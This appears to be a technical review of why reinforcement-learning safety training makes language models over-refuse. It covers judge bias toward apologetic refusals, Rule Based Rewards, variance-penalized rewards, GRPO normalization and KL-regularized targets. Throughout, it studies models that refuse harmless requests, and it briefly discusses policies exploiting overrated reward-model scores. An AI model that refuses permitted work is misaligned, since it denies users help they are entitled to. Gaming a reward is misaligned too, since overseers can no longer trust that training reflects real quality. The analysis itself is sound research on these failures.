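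General-purpose language models that serve as judges have a similar weakness. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, asked 11 of them to compare a response with a copy that began with an apologetic refusal. The correct verdict was always a tie. GPT-4 Turbo, a 2023 model, favored the apologetic copy by a net 97 percentage points, and GPT-4o favored it by 83. But Command R Plus was almost neutral, and the smaller Command R preferred the original by 49 points. In a more realistic test, which compared responses from different models, adding the apology to one model's responses changed its win rate by at most 15 points.

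Larger judges were not consistently more robust. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 favored the apology by 66 points, and the 8-billion-parameter version favored it by 48. But in all three guard families that Feng and colleagues tested at two sizes, refusal sentences swayed the smaller guard more often, by 6 to 7.5 points on average.

### Rule Based Rewards

A shortage of bad refusals in a reward model's training data had a more drastic effect at OpenAI. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) describe a training run with human ratings in which the policy got a perfect safety score but ended up refusing every harmless request in the evaluation set.

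Annotators rated four responses to each prompt from 1 to 7. Their instructions called for diverse responses but didn't specify how often the responses to a harmless request should include a low-rated refusal. Only a third of those sets contained one. The reward model was therefore trained on about three times as many good refusals as bad ones. This safety data made up only 1 percent of its training data, but that was enough to make the model favor refusals. The team fixed the problem by replacing one response to each harmless request with a refusal from a list of about 50 and training the model again.

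Average reward across the whole mix of training prompts is enough to explain why the policy collapsed into refusal, without the variance explanation. On harmless prompts, the faulty reward model gave refusals almost the same average score as helpful answers, so a policy that refused everything would lose almost nothing. It would gain a lot on the prompts that called for a refusal, where annotators gave 7 to a perfect refusal and 1 to forbidden content.

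The team's alternative, Rule Based Rewards, breaks the judgment into yes/no statements about a response, such as whether it apologizes, declines the request, criticizes the user or contains forbidden content. A language model, the grader, estimates the probability that each statement is true. The total reward for a prompt and response is then:

R_total = R_helpful + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w_Nφ_N

R_helpful is the score from a reward model trained only on helpfulness, the φs are mostly the grader's probabilities, and the ws are weights. The team fitted the weights so that an ideal response would score higher than flawed ones. The ideal depends on the request, so a short, polite refusal ranks highest for a request for criminal advice and low for a harmless question.

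In human evaluations, the policy trained with the corrected human ratings produced no unsafe content but refused 15.3 percent of harmless requests. The policy trained with Rule Based Rewards avoided unsafe content in 97.3 percent of its responses and refused 3.0 percent of harmless requests. A policy trained only for helpfulness avoided unsafe content in 93.6 percent of its responses and refused 1.9 percent of harmless requests.

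#### What happened with smaller graders

Mu and colleagues then varied the size of the grader while keeping the policy medium-sized and the helpfulness model large. The largest grader was comparable in size to GPT-4, and the smallest used about 0.001 percent as much training compute. In the table, a ranking error means the total reward was higher for a flawed response than for the ideal one.

| Grader | Accuracy on yes/no statements | Ranking errors, requests to refuse | Ranking errors, requests to answer |
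|---|---|---|---|
| Extra small | 43.78% | 5.18% | 32.67% |
| Small | 68.05% | 0.85% | 17.33% |
| Medium | 74.84% | 0.57% | 5.43% |
| Large | 93.63% | 0.28% | 1.52% |

Even the weakest grader usually ranked responses correctly when a request called for a refusal, but it got about one comparison in three wrong when the model should have answered. Consistent with this, policies trained with larger graders were about as safe as those trained with smaller ones but over-refused less. Mu and colleagues suggest that with small graders, the reward mainly encouraged refusal. The policies' refusal style was good with small graders, somewhat worse with mid-sized ones and good again with the largest.

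Some of the small graders' answers were probably close to useless. The extra small grader was right about whether a response declined the request 5.6 percent of the time, and the small one was right 94.4 percent of the time. For forbidden content, the figures were 7.4 and 92.5 percent. Each pair adds up to almost exactly 100, as it would if one grader nearly always answered "yes" and the other nearly always answered "no". The reward uses the graders' probabilities instead of their answers, so it may still contain some useful information.

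#### Changes to the prompts and the reward

The default training mix had equal numbers of harmless requests and requests the model should refuse outright. Changing that ratio raised or lowered safety and over-refusal together. Training on a larger share of safety-related prompts made the policy safer and slightly raised over-refusal. Prompts about self-harm, which called for a gentler refusal, were initially a quarter as common as harmless requests. Making them about equally common improved the style of those refusals without hurting the other safety measures.

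The other ablations changed the reward or the starting point. With the default setup, the medium-sized policy refused 6.3 percent of harmless requests. Removing the helpfulness score from the safety prompts raised this to 8.7 percent, a difference small enough to be noise. Skipping the initial supervised training on ideal responses raised it to 11.2 percent, and two sets of hand-chosen weights gave 9.7 and 12.3 percent. The reward model trained on human ratings produced 24.7 percent by itself but only 8.3 percent once the rules were added. (The paper's table of raw results appears to have its safety and over-refusal headings swapped for these runs, so the figures here follow its text.)

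A small judge is less of a handicap now than in 2024, at least if it has had specialized training. In Feng and colleagues' tests, Qwen3Guard-0.6B scored 76.3 on F1, a combined measure of missed harm and false alarms, compared with 79.0 for the 8-billion-parameter version.

Developers have also changed what they ask judges to reward. The rating guidelines in *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) score a refusal 0 for harmlessness unless it offers a meaningful next step or tries to reduce the harm. In *RAPO* (2026), the judge scores refusals of benign questions 0. Kim and Kumar combine two scores on harmless prompts, one from a helpfulness model and one from a language model that checks for refusals. A high score for refusals therefore results from how developers define the judge's task.

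### Rewards that subtract uncertainty

A reward that penalizes variance can directly favor refusals. Developers add such penalties to stop a policy from exploiting responses that a judge overrates. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) proposes scoring each response with several reward models, averaging the scores and subtracting a multiple of their variance. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) instead uses one model that predicts a distribution of rewards and subtracts a multiple of an uncertainty estimate. Both penalties depend on uncertainty about the score of a single response, not on the spread of scores across many responses.

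A reward equal to the mean score minus k standard deviations can favor a refusal over a safe answer with a higher mean. For example, if a refusal scores 0.95 ± 0.02 and a safe answer scores 0.97 ± 0.10, then with k = 1 the refusal gets 0.93 and the answer gets 0.87. The answer loses only because the judge's score for it has a larger standard deviation. The two tie at k = 0.25, and the answer wins at any smaller k.

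This reversal can't happen if the standard deviation is that of a pass/fail reward. The penalized score is then p − k√(p(1 − p)), which rises with p whenever p is above one half. For the earlier pass rates of 99 and 80 percent, k = 1 gives 0.89 and 0.40, so the penalty widens the lead that refusals already had.

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that several of these penalties are versions of one formula:

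r̃ = −β log E[ e^(−r/β) ]

E is the average over the judge's possible scores for a response, and r̃ replaces the ordinary score. r̃ approaches the mean when β is very large and the lowest possible score as β approaches zero. If the possible scores follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, r̃ equals μ − σ²/(2β). Hahami and colleagues suggest using the KL coefficient for β by default, so that developers don't have to choose a separate penalty.

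With that default, the KL coefficient could determine whether a refusal scores higher than an answer. In the example above, it does whenever β is below 0.24. Lee and colleagues set the KL coefficient to 0.001, as did Kim and Kumar. At that value, the refusal gets 0.75 and the answer −4.03, even though the original scores run from 0 to 1. Hahami and colleagues warn that at small β, the bell-curve version can fall below the lowest score that any reward model gave, which the exact formula never does. They also allow the two coefficients to be set separately.

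All of this assumes that the uncertainty estimate is reliable. In one task in *Helping or Herding?* (2023), all the reward models in an ensemble favored short responses, so combining them helped little. Guards trained on data in which refusals are always harmless might likewise share a bias about refusals, and the penalty would not correct it because the guards would agree. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) argues that estimating such shared errors requires information from outside the ensemble.

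Another group of methods penalizes bad outcomes across many responses, even if the judge is certain about each one. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes maximizing the average reward over the worst fraction of responses. If that fraction is 20 percent, a policy whose safe answers pass 80 percent of the time scores 0, because the worst fifth of its responses all fail. A policy whose refusals pass 99 percent of the time scores 0.95. Before any KL penalty, the gap between the two policies is therefore 0.95, compared with 0.19 under the ordinary average. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) also targets rare, severe harm, by requiring the policy to put less probability on highly harmful responses than the reference model does.

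Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, maximize helpfulness while requiring the average harm score plus K standard deviations to stay below a limit. Refusing makes the limit easier to meet because it lowers both the average and the standard deviation. But K shrinks as the sample grows, so the standard deviation counts for less. In the simplest version, K is only about 0.05 for 1,000 responses at 95 percent confidence, though Chittepu and colleagues use a stricter version during training. Once the policy meets the limit, further refusals bring no benefit unless they score well on helpfulness.

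No one appears to have published refusal rates for a policy trained on a safety reward that subtracts the judge's uncertainty. The numerical example shows only that such a reward could favor refusals. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025) made a reward model pessimistic in a different way, by training it to give low scores to policies that exploit it. They tested it on summaries and movie-review text, where refusal isn't a natural way to score well.

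The closest measurements come from *SafeCap* (2026), which trains models that respond to images as well as text. One of its rewards subtracts a multiple of estimated risk from usefulness. This reward produced higher refusal rates than the paper's main objective: 63.4 versus 55.2 percent on FigStep and 29.6 versus 21.7 percent on VLSBench, both safety benchmarks, and 1.8 versus 0.9 percent on MM-Vet, a general benchmark. However, the penalty applied to the risk itself, not to the judge's uncertainty about it.

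## Reward variance and the policy gradient

Unless developers add a penalty for uncertainty, training maximizes average reward, so a refusal gains from scoring higher on average, not from getting the same score every time. The spread of rewards still affects how fast the policy changes and how easily it can change back. In GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation, the spread can also alter which responses training favors.

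### Why a steady score is no advantage

For a prompt x, the gradient of the average reward is

∇E[r] = E[ r(x, y) ∇log π(y|x) ]

Here ∇log π(y|x) is the direction in which to adjust the model's weights to make response y more likely. Each sampled response contributes its own direction, multiplied by its score. Variance depends on squared scores, but the formula uses the score itself, so fluctuations around an average score cancel out over many samples.

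Now sort the responses to one prompt into refusals, with share q and average score m_R, and all other responses, with average score m_O. The gradient with respect to the log-odds of refusing, log(q/(1 − q)), is

q(1 − q)(m_R − m_O)

Suppose refusals always pass and make up a quarter of the rollouts, while other responses pass 60 percent of the time. The mean score is 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.70. Before any division by the standard deviation, refusals have an average advantage of +0.30 and other responses −0.10, so refusals become more common.

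If the judge instead gave every non-refusal a constant 0.6, the variance of their rewards would fall from 0.24 to zero, but the expected shift toward refusal would be the same. If refusals scored a constant 0.6 and non-refusals still passed 60 percent of the time, the expected shift would be zero, even though rewards for refusals would be much steadier. With only eight rollouts, a few unlucky failures can push the policy toward refusal in a given step, but lucky passes cancel this out on average.

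Variation in the other responses' scores can even work against refusal. In the example, suppose the answers that pass differ recognizably from those that fail, perhaps because they leave out a dangerous detail. A passing answer has the same advantage as a refusal, +0.30, and a failing answer has −0.70. Training removes the failing answers, and the average score of the remaining answers rises to 1. Refusals and passing answers began at 25 and 45 percent of rollouts, so if both grew in proportion, refusals would settle at about 36 percent. If every answer scored 0.6 instead, training would not favor any answer over another, and refusals would take over. The policy in this example drifts to near-total refusal only if it can't learn which answers pass, or if it learns to refuse before it learns which answers pass.

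### How refusal becomes hard to reverse

As refusals become more common, all eight responses get the same score in more groups, so those groups contribute no reward gradient. The table continues the example, in which refusals always pass and other responses pass 60 percent of the time.

| Share of refusals | Groups of eight that all pass | Groups with at least one other response |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 6% | nearly 100% |
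| 50% | 17% | nearly 100% |
| 75% | 43% | 90% |
| 95% | 85% | 34% |
| 99% | 97% | 8% |

When 95 percent of responses are refusals, the groups that still carry a signal contain at least one failed answer, so their updates still favor refusal. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) describes this slowdown for GRPO with two classes of response. The policy shifts toward the class with the higher average normalized advantage, at a speed proportional to [q(1 − q)]², where q is one class's share of responses. For the same gap in advantage, a policy that refuses 95 percent of the time changes about 28 times more slowly than one that refuses half the time.

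On harmful prompts, a pass/fail safety reward never favors a safe answer over a refusal, since both score 1. Losing the signal does more damage on harmless prompts, where a developer may have added a penalty for refusing. If the policy refuses such a prompt 99 percent of the time, only 8 percent of groups of eight contain an answer to learn from. In the other 92 percent, all eight responses are refusals with the same penalty, which cancels out when GRPO subtracts the group mean.

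The policy can still recover. A single answer among seven refusals gets an advantage of +2.65, the largest possible in a group of eight. A 300-step run like those of Lee and colleagues includes about 2,880 borderline prompts. If the policy refused each 99 percent of the time, roughly 220 groups would still contain an answer. Whether those groups are enough depends on how far learning from one prompt carries over to others.

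The same problem occurs when every rollout is harmful. *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* gives the probability that a group of G responses includes both safe and unsafe ones:

P_mix = 1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

where p is the probability that a response is safe. P_mix approaches zero as p approaches either 0 or 1. In the experiments, half of the eight-response groups were entirely unsafe. GRPO assigns these groups the same zero advantages as entirely safe ones, so the reward gives the policy no direction toward safety.

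Terms other than the reward may still change the policy during training. One is the entropy bonus, which some developers add to favor variety in the model's output. When all the reachable responses are unsafe, the bonus spreads probability among them without making any safer. Consistent with this, unsafe responses to difficult prompts stayed frequent in the experiments while their meanings grew more diverse. By the same reasoning, an entropy bonus might only vary the wording of a policy's refusals.

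### Low reward variance slows learning in every direction

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-known theory of reward variance in this kind of training. It defines reward variance as the variance of the reward over the responses a policy gives to a prompt. This equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two sampled responses, so it's low whenever the reward model gives similar scores to the responses the policy is likely to produce.

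Razin and colleagues' main theorem is that the time training takes to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to V^(−1/3), where V is the reward variance averaged over the training prompts at the start. A thousandfold cut in variance therefore raises the minimum time tenfold. The proof builds on *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (2023), which showed that the expected gradient for a prompt is close to zero when the standard deviation of its rewards is small. Razin and colleagues then show that the higher derivatives are small too, so the objective is, in their terms, flat, and the gradient can't quickly recover.

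When a prompt's reward variance is low, its expected gradient nearly vanishes whether the average reward is close to its best value or far from it, so a flat objective doesn't mean that the policy is good. The earlier paper proves the same for PPO and explains why adaptive optimizers such as Adam don't solve the problem. These optimizers rescale the gradient of the whole batch, so prompts with low variance still contribute little compared with other prompts.

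Razin and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model with several reward models, using a method that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. One reward model ranked all responses perfectly, but its scores were squeezed together, which reduced the variance to 0.111. The five ordinary reward models were much less accurate but had variances of 0.314 to 0.630. Training with the perfectly accurate model raised the true reward significantly more slowly than training with the ordinary ones. Across the reward models, variance had a correlation of 0.98 with the gain in training reward after one pass through the data, and 0.83 with the gain in true reward.

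These results support the claim that refusal can be hard to reverse. The same judge can produce high variance for a policy that sometimes refuses and low variance for one that almost always does. In the earlier example, the variance is 0.21 when 25 percent of rollouts are refusals and 0.02 when 95 percent are. This drop raises the theorem's lower bound on the time by a factor of only about 2.2, but the actual time can be much longer.

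The theorem concerns reward variance across all of a policy's responses, and low variance slows movement toward refusal as much as movement away from it. If a judge gave every response almost the same score, a policy that didn't already refuse would be slow to start refusing. These results therefore don't support the claim that policies drift toward refusal because refusals get steady scores.

### What division by the standard deviation changes

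As the *CopyShield* rewards showed, GRPO can turn a tiny difference between scores into a full-sized update. If four refusals score 0.99 and four answers score 0.93, each refusal has an advantage of +1 and each answer −1, the same as with scores of 1 and 0. Without the division by the group's standard deviation, the advantages would be ±0.03 for the first pair of scores and ±0.5 for the second. A judge that scores refusals only slightly higher than answers can therefore push a policy toward refusal as hard as one that fails every answer.

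*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026), a study of recommendation systems, makes the same point about groups with a single exception. One reward above seven equal ones gets the same advantage as one hit among seven misses, however small the difference. The squared advantages add up to the same total in every group whose scores differ at all. If the differences are no larger than the errors in the scores, normalization gives those errors as much weight as a real difference.

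If every response in a group is a refusal, a judge that returns probabilities might score them all between 0.990 and 0.995. Because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, even that small spread is enough for it to favor some wordings strongly over others. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) tested the effect of noisy, closely spaced scores by removing this division. With a reward model trained on preferences, the quality and diversity of responses improved. On mathematics problems with exact pass/fail rewards, the division made little difference.

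In these examples, normalization magnifies an existing difference in average score. It can also create a preference between two kinds of response with equal averages. Suppose a group has four refusals that always score 0.8 and four answers that each have a seven-in-eight chance of scoring 0.9 and a one-in-eight chance of scoring 0.1. Both kinds average 0.8, so without the division each has an expected advantage of zero.

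In 59 percent of such groups, all four answers score 0.9. The standard deviation is then only 0.05, and the answers' advantages add up to +4. If one answer scores 0.1 instead, the standard deviation rises to 0.25, and the answers' combined advantage is only −0.8. A rare failure lowers the combined advantage by less than its size in points would suggest, because it also increases the standard deviation, which GRPO divides by. Averaged over all possible groups, the answers' combined advantage is about +1.9 and the refusals' is about −1.9, so normalization here favors the responses whose scores vary more.

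With different numbers, normalization favors refusals. Suppose refusals still score 0.8 every time, while answers score 0.75 four times out of five and 1.0 the fifth time. The averages are again equal, but now the refusals receive a combined advantage of about +1.2. Normalization favors whichever kind of response usually scores higher, even if rare high scores bring the other kind up to the same average. Steadiness can't explain the result, because refusals are steadier in both examples but favored only in this one.

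*What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025) shows that in groups of two, only the ranking of the two responses matters, not the size of the difference between their rewards. In the example with rare failures, an answer would rank above a refusal seven times out of eight.

Bereket and Leskovec (2025) found in *Uncalibrated Reasoning* that this bias can change what a model ends up learning. They trained models to predict the probability of yes/no outcomes, with a reward based on how much probability the model had given to what actually happened. In a small simulation, GRPO pushed the predictions to the most extreme values available. The average gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies was 0.239, compared with 0.002 after they removed the division by the group's standard deviation. When they trained Qwen3-4B to predict the results of gene-editing experiments, the gap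 was 0.292 with the division and 0.036 without it. PPO, which doesn't use this division, didn't have the problem in either test.

Bereket and Leskovec explain the result as a feedback loop. As predictions become more extreme, a wrong one produces a larger spread of rewards. GRPO then divides the penalty for that prediction by a larger number, and the smaller penalty lets predictions become more extreme still. The experiment shows that a policy trained with GRPO can settle on behavior that doesn't maximize its average reward, though it isn't direct evidence about refusal because its rewards depended on random outcomes.

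A pass/fail safety reward limits the effect. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) derives that, for pass/fail rewards and large groups, GRPO maximizes 2 arcsin √p, where p is the pass rate on a prompt. Dr. GRPO, which doesn't divide by the rewards' standard deviation, maximizes p itself. Since 2 arcsin √p always rises with p, GRPO still favors the response that passes more often.

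GRPO weights each prompt by 1/√(p(1 − p)), where p is the pass rate. This factor is 2 at a pass rate of 50 percent and about 7 at 98 percent, so gains on very easy and very hard prompts count for more. The weighting partly offsets the slowdown near total refusal. GRPO's gradient at a pass rate of 98 percent is 28 percent as large as at 50 percent, while Dr. GRPO's is 8 percent as large. These figures assume large groups. At a pass rate of 98 percent, most groups of eight would produce no gradient under either method.

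### A comparison of reward forms

The experiment by Lee and colleagues comes closest to testing the variance explanation, because they changed the form of the reward while keeping the judge and the prompts the same. They used GRPO to train a small adapter for each of two models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The main reward on harmful prompts used the probability of harm given by Jev, the commercial judge named in the study's title. The binary version was 1 if that probability was below 0.5 and 0 otherwise.

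Other conditions added GPT-4o-mini as a second judge, either for responses where Jev's verdict was uncertain or for all responses to harmful prompts. One condition replaced Jev with WildGuard, and another added a helpfulness score on harmless prompts. In the table, attack success is the share of 300 harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark that drew a harmful response. Each pair of figures gives the results for the two seeds.

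| Model and reward | Harmful-prompt groups without signal | Attack success | Refusals on OR-Bench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, before training | — | 28.7% | 28.7% |
| Jev probability | 75% / 70% | 4.0% / 15.3% | 25.6% / 15.7% |
| Jev binary | 92% / 92% | 16.3% / 16.7% | 9.0% / 24.0% |
| Jev probability, GPT-4o-mini if uncertain | 74% / 77% | 2.3% / 9.7% | 49.7% / 39.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini binary | 88% / 87% | 6.0% / 7.7% | 29.7% / 31.5% |
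| Jev probability plus helpfulness | 75% / 67% | 1.7% / 3.3% | 42.8% / 22.9% |
| WildGuard probability | 72% / 74% | 4.0% / 6.3% | 59.1% / 19.6% |
| Qwen, before training | — | 24.0% | 17.9% |
| Jev probability | 40% / 40% | 5.3% / 4.7% | 47.8% / 76.9% |
| Jev probability, GPT-4o-mini if uncertain | 47% / 45% | 6.0% / 23.7% | 74.3% / 17.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini binary | 85% / 86% | 17.0% / 19.7% | 19.2% / 15.5% |
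| Jev probability plus helpfulness | 33% / 36% | 2.7% / 11.7% | 70.2% / 26.6% |

Groups without a signal do not seem to be enough to cause over-refusal. With the binary Jev reward on Llama, 92 percent of harmful-prompt groups had no signal, yet refusals on OR-Bench-Hard fell below their starting rate in both runs. On Qwen, the highest refusal rates came from rewards that left fewer than half of the groups without a signal, and the binary reward from GPT-4o-mini barely changed the rate. However, these shares cover only harmful prompts, while OR-Bench-Hard tests harmless ones.

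Rewards within a group also varied much more under the binary rewards than under the Jev probability. Among Llama groups with a signal in the first 50 steps, the standard deviations were about 0.41 and 0.06, respectively. Lee and colleagues describe the binary signal as oversized, but their training divided rewards by the standard deviation within each group, so both led to advantages of the same overall size. The difference would have mattered more in a method without that division.

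Over-refusal correlated more closely with attack success than with the share of groups without a signal. The four Qwen runs that reduced attack success to 6 percent or less all refused at least 47.8 percent of OR-Bench-Hard, while the other four refused at most 26.6 percent. The pattern is weaker on Llama, though the three runs with attack success above 15 percent all ended with fewer refusals than before training.

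*Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* reports the same pattern across four models trained with plain GRPO. For Qwen3-4B, harmful responses on HarmBench fell only from 38.2 to 32.6 percent, and over-refusal on XSTest stayed at 0.8 percent. For an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, harmful responses fell from 52.3 to 18.8 percent, and over-refusal rose from 0.4 to 25.6 percent. The other two models were in between on both measures. Neither study was designed to test this relationship, but one would expect it if policies became safer partly by refusing more.

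Every reward that Lee and colleagues tested also scored answers higher on average than refusals on harmless prompts, which made up 60 percent of the training pool. Some of the borderline harmless prompts came from the larger OR-Bench collection, although the researchers removed any overlap with the test prompts. The Qwen run whose refusal rate rose from 17.9 to 76.9 percent therefore can't have learned to refuse from its rewards on harmless prompts. More likely, refusals it learned on harmful prompts spread to harmless ones. Because every reward favored answering harmless prompts, the experiment also doesn't test a pure safety reward, under which refusals might have risen further.

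The two seeds often gave very different results. Qwen refused 74.3 percent of the benchmark in one run and 17.7 percent in another with the same reward. Llama trained with the WildGuard reward refused 59.1 and 19.6 percent. Of the 20 runs, 12 ended with a higher refusal rate than the starting model. Refusal rates changed less on XSTest, whose prompts are easier. Llama began at 8.0 percent and ended between 2.8 and 9.6 percent, while Qwen began at 8.4 percent and ended between 5.2 and 24.4 percent.

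In two other Llama runs with the Jev probability reward, Lee and colleagues raised the KL coefficient from 0.001 to 0.01 and halved the learning rate, so the effects of the two changes can't be separated. The policies stayed closer to the original model, ending with a median divergence of 0.06 per token instead of 0.27 to 0.40. Attack success ended at 3.3 and 8.7 percent. In pairwise comparisons on AlpacaEval, these policies beat the original model 37.0 and 35.5 percent of the time, compared with 22.7 and 34.1 percent in the main setting.

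A third run kept the coefficient at 0.001 and multiplied the learning rate by 2.5. Attack success was 8.3 percent and the AlpacaEval win rate was 29.6 percent. The paper's tables omit OR-Bench-Hard refusals for all three runs, so we can't tell from them whether a stronger KL penalty reduces over-refusal.

### Refusals must occur before training can reinforce them

GRPO can only raise the probability of responses that the policy samples. If the policy refuses a harmful prompt 1 percent of the time, 92 percent of eight-rollout groups contain no refusal, no matter how highly the judge would have scored one. Razin and colleagues prove a related result for a simplified policy in which every response has its own adjustable score. Their bound on the time needed to learn a good response is inversely proportional to that response's starting probability, even when the reward model strongly favors it.

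The defender in *CHASE* had this problem. Its reward was 0 for complying with a harmful request and between 0.55 and 1 for refusing, depending on the quality of the refusal. The training set had about 800 harmful prompts that the model already refused and about 800 rewritten ones that it complied with. Almost any refusal of a rewritten prompt would have had a large advantage, but most groups of responses to these prompts contained no refusals.

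The researchers call this the "GRPO variance problem" and say that the signal nearly vanishes for both kinds of prompt. That is true when every response complies, because all the scores are 0. It may not be true when every response is a refusal, because the refusals' quality scores can differ and normalization would magnify even small differences. Training on those prompts could therefore have changed how the model refuses.

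The refusal rate on rewritten prompts still rose from zero to 48 percent. Despite the measured starting rate of zero, the model could have refused occasionally in thousands of rollouts, and a lone refusal gets a very large advantage. Learning may also have carried over from the prompts that the model already refused. After the supervised stage, the model refused none of 100 ordinary instructions. After both stages, it complied with only 44.4 percent of XSTest's safe prompts, but this figure doesn't show how much of the over-refusal GRPO caused.

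In *Knowing When to Quit*, Guan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) studied another kind of refusal, in which a model declines to answer a problem it can't solve. The main task was to combine given numbers into an arithmetic expression that equals a target value. A correct answer earned +1, a refusal 0 and a wrong answer −1. Under this reward, Qwen3-8B's refusal rate fell from 13.9 to 0.5 percent, while Qwen3-14B's rose from 7.9 to 24.6 percent.

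Guan and colleagues attribute the smaller model's failure to a shortage of refusals in its rollouts. But it started with more refusals than the larger model, so the shortage can't be the whole explanation. Average reward probably mattered too. If a model solves a puzzle in a fraction a of its attempts, attempting it earns 2a − 1 on average, which is more than a refusal earns when a is above one half. The 8-billion-parameter model solved about 69 percent of the puzzles it attempted, so refusing was usually the worse choice.

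Raising the reward for refusal to 0.5 should have made refusing the better choice on any puzzle the model solved less than 75 percent of the time. But the refusal rate ended at only 0.6 percent, which suggests that refusals were too rare on the hardest puzzles.

Guan and colleagues supplied the missing refusals by turning failed attempts into refusals. They kept the reasoning, replaced the wrong answer with an admission of failure, and added the result to the training batch with a reward of 0, alongside the original failure at −1. The smaller model's refusal rate rose to 37.2 percent, and its accuracy rose slightly, to 61.0 percent. On Sudoku puzzles, which weren't part of the training, it refused 36.6 percent of the time and kept nearly all of its accuracy. By contrast, a model trained to imitate a fixed set of correct solutions and refusals refused 95 percent of the Sudoku puzzles and solved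 none.

Most chat models have already learned to refuse harmful requests, so their rollouts usually include refusals. The non-thinking model in the Qwen3Guard experiment started with a refusal rate of 12.9 percent, at which about two-thirds of eight-response groups would contain at least one refusal. Safe answers to harmful requests may be much rarer, and a reward that ranks them above refusals has no effect until the policy produces such an answer.

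## The KL penalty and concentration on one kind of response

The KL penalty should limit the drift toward refusal, since it penalizes the policy for moving away from a reference model that often answers. The size of this effect depends on the penalty's coefficient, β, and on how much higher refusals score than safe answers. For any reward, exactly one distribution of responses maximizes reward minus penalty, so we can calculate the distribution that training should reach and compare it with the actual result.

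### The target distribution

For a single prompt, the objective is

J(π) = Σ π(y) [ r(y) − β log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) ]

where the sum runs over all possible responses y. Now define a new distribution:

π\*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp( r(y)/β ) / Z

Z is the sum of π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) over all responses, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this definition for r(y) and substituting the result into the objective gives

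J(π) = β log Z − β · KL( π ‖ π\* )

The first term doesn't depend on the policy. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions match, so the objective is highest when π equals the target distribution, π\*. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) interprets π\* as an updated belief, with the reference model as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

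Z cancels when we compare two responses, a and b:

π\*(a) / π\*(b) = [ π_ref(a) / π_ref(b) ] · exp( (r(a) − r(b)) / β )

If the two rewards are equal, the exponential is 1 and the reference model's ratio stays the same, whatever β is. If a's reward is higher than b's by β, the ratio is multiplied by about 2.7. A lead of 5β multiplies it by about 150, and a lead of 10β by about 22,000. The same formula works for whole kinds of response, such as refusals, if all responses of a kind earn the same reward.

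Suppose the reference model refuses a prompt 20 percent of the time, answers safely 50 percent of the time and answers harmfully 30 percent of the time. If refusals and safe answers both earn 1 and harmful answers earn 0, the target has almost no harmful answers when β is small. Refusals and safe answers keep their ratio of two to five, so the target refuses about 29 percent of the time.

Now suppose refusals earn 0.99, safe answers 0.93 and harmful answers 0.1.

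| β | Refusals | Safe answers | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 28.8% | 63.9% | 7.3% |
| 0.1 | 42.2% | 57.8% | 0.01% |
| 0.01 | 99.4% | 0.6% | almost none |
| 0.001 | almost 100% | almost none | almost none |

A lead of 0.06 has little effect at β = 0.5 but a decisive one at β = 0.01. In this example, refusals need a lead of only about 3.9β to reach 95 percent of responses, which is 0.004 at β = 0.001. A large β keeps refusals from dominating, but it also preserves some of the reference model's harmful answers.

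Steady scores give refusals no advantage here, just as in the policy gradient. Suppose half of the safe answers earned 1.00 and the other half 0.86, keeping their average at 0.93. At β = 0.01, the target would refuse 23 percent of the time instead of 99 percent, because the best answers now outscore refusals. The wider spread helps safe answers only if the policy can learn which of them earn 1.00.

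GRPO doesn't optimize exactly this target, because it normalizes the reward but not the KL penalty. It divides the reward by its standard deviation, which is at most 0.5 for scores between 0 and 1. This at least doubles the weight of the reward relative to the penalty, so the penalty is weaker in practice than the value of β suggests.

### Reverse and forward KL

KL divergence depends on the order of the two distributions. Reverse KL, KL(π ‖ π\*), averages over the policy's own responses, while forward KL, KL(π\* ‖ π), averages over the target's. Suppose the target refuses 29 percent of the time and the policy always refuses. The reverse divergence is only about 1.25, because the average excludes answers the policy never produces. The forward divergence is infinite, because the target often produces answers that have zero probability under the policy.

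For this reason, people often call reverse KL "mode-seeking" and forward KL "mass-covering". The training objective minimizes reverse KL to the target, and this is a common explanation for mode collapse. Li, Li and colleagues give this explanation for GRPO in *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026). Their alternative, which approximates forward KL, raised a quality score on the text version of the NP-Bench benchmark from 40.1 to 43.9 percent. But it also uses a different target, with probabilities proportional to reward, so the improvement may not come from switching to forward KL.

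GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, attribute the problem to the target distribution. The reward, the reference model, β and the type of penalty together determine that target. A policy that matched it perfectly would have zero divergence in both directions but would still give nearly identical responses if the target were concentrated on them. When β is as low as 0.001, ordinary differences in reward concentrate the target on what is effectively a single solution. When rewards are equal, the responses that the reference model favored remain more likely, and lowering β does not raise the relative probability of the rarer ones.

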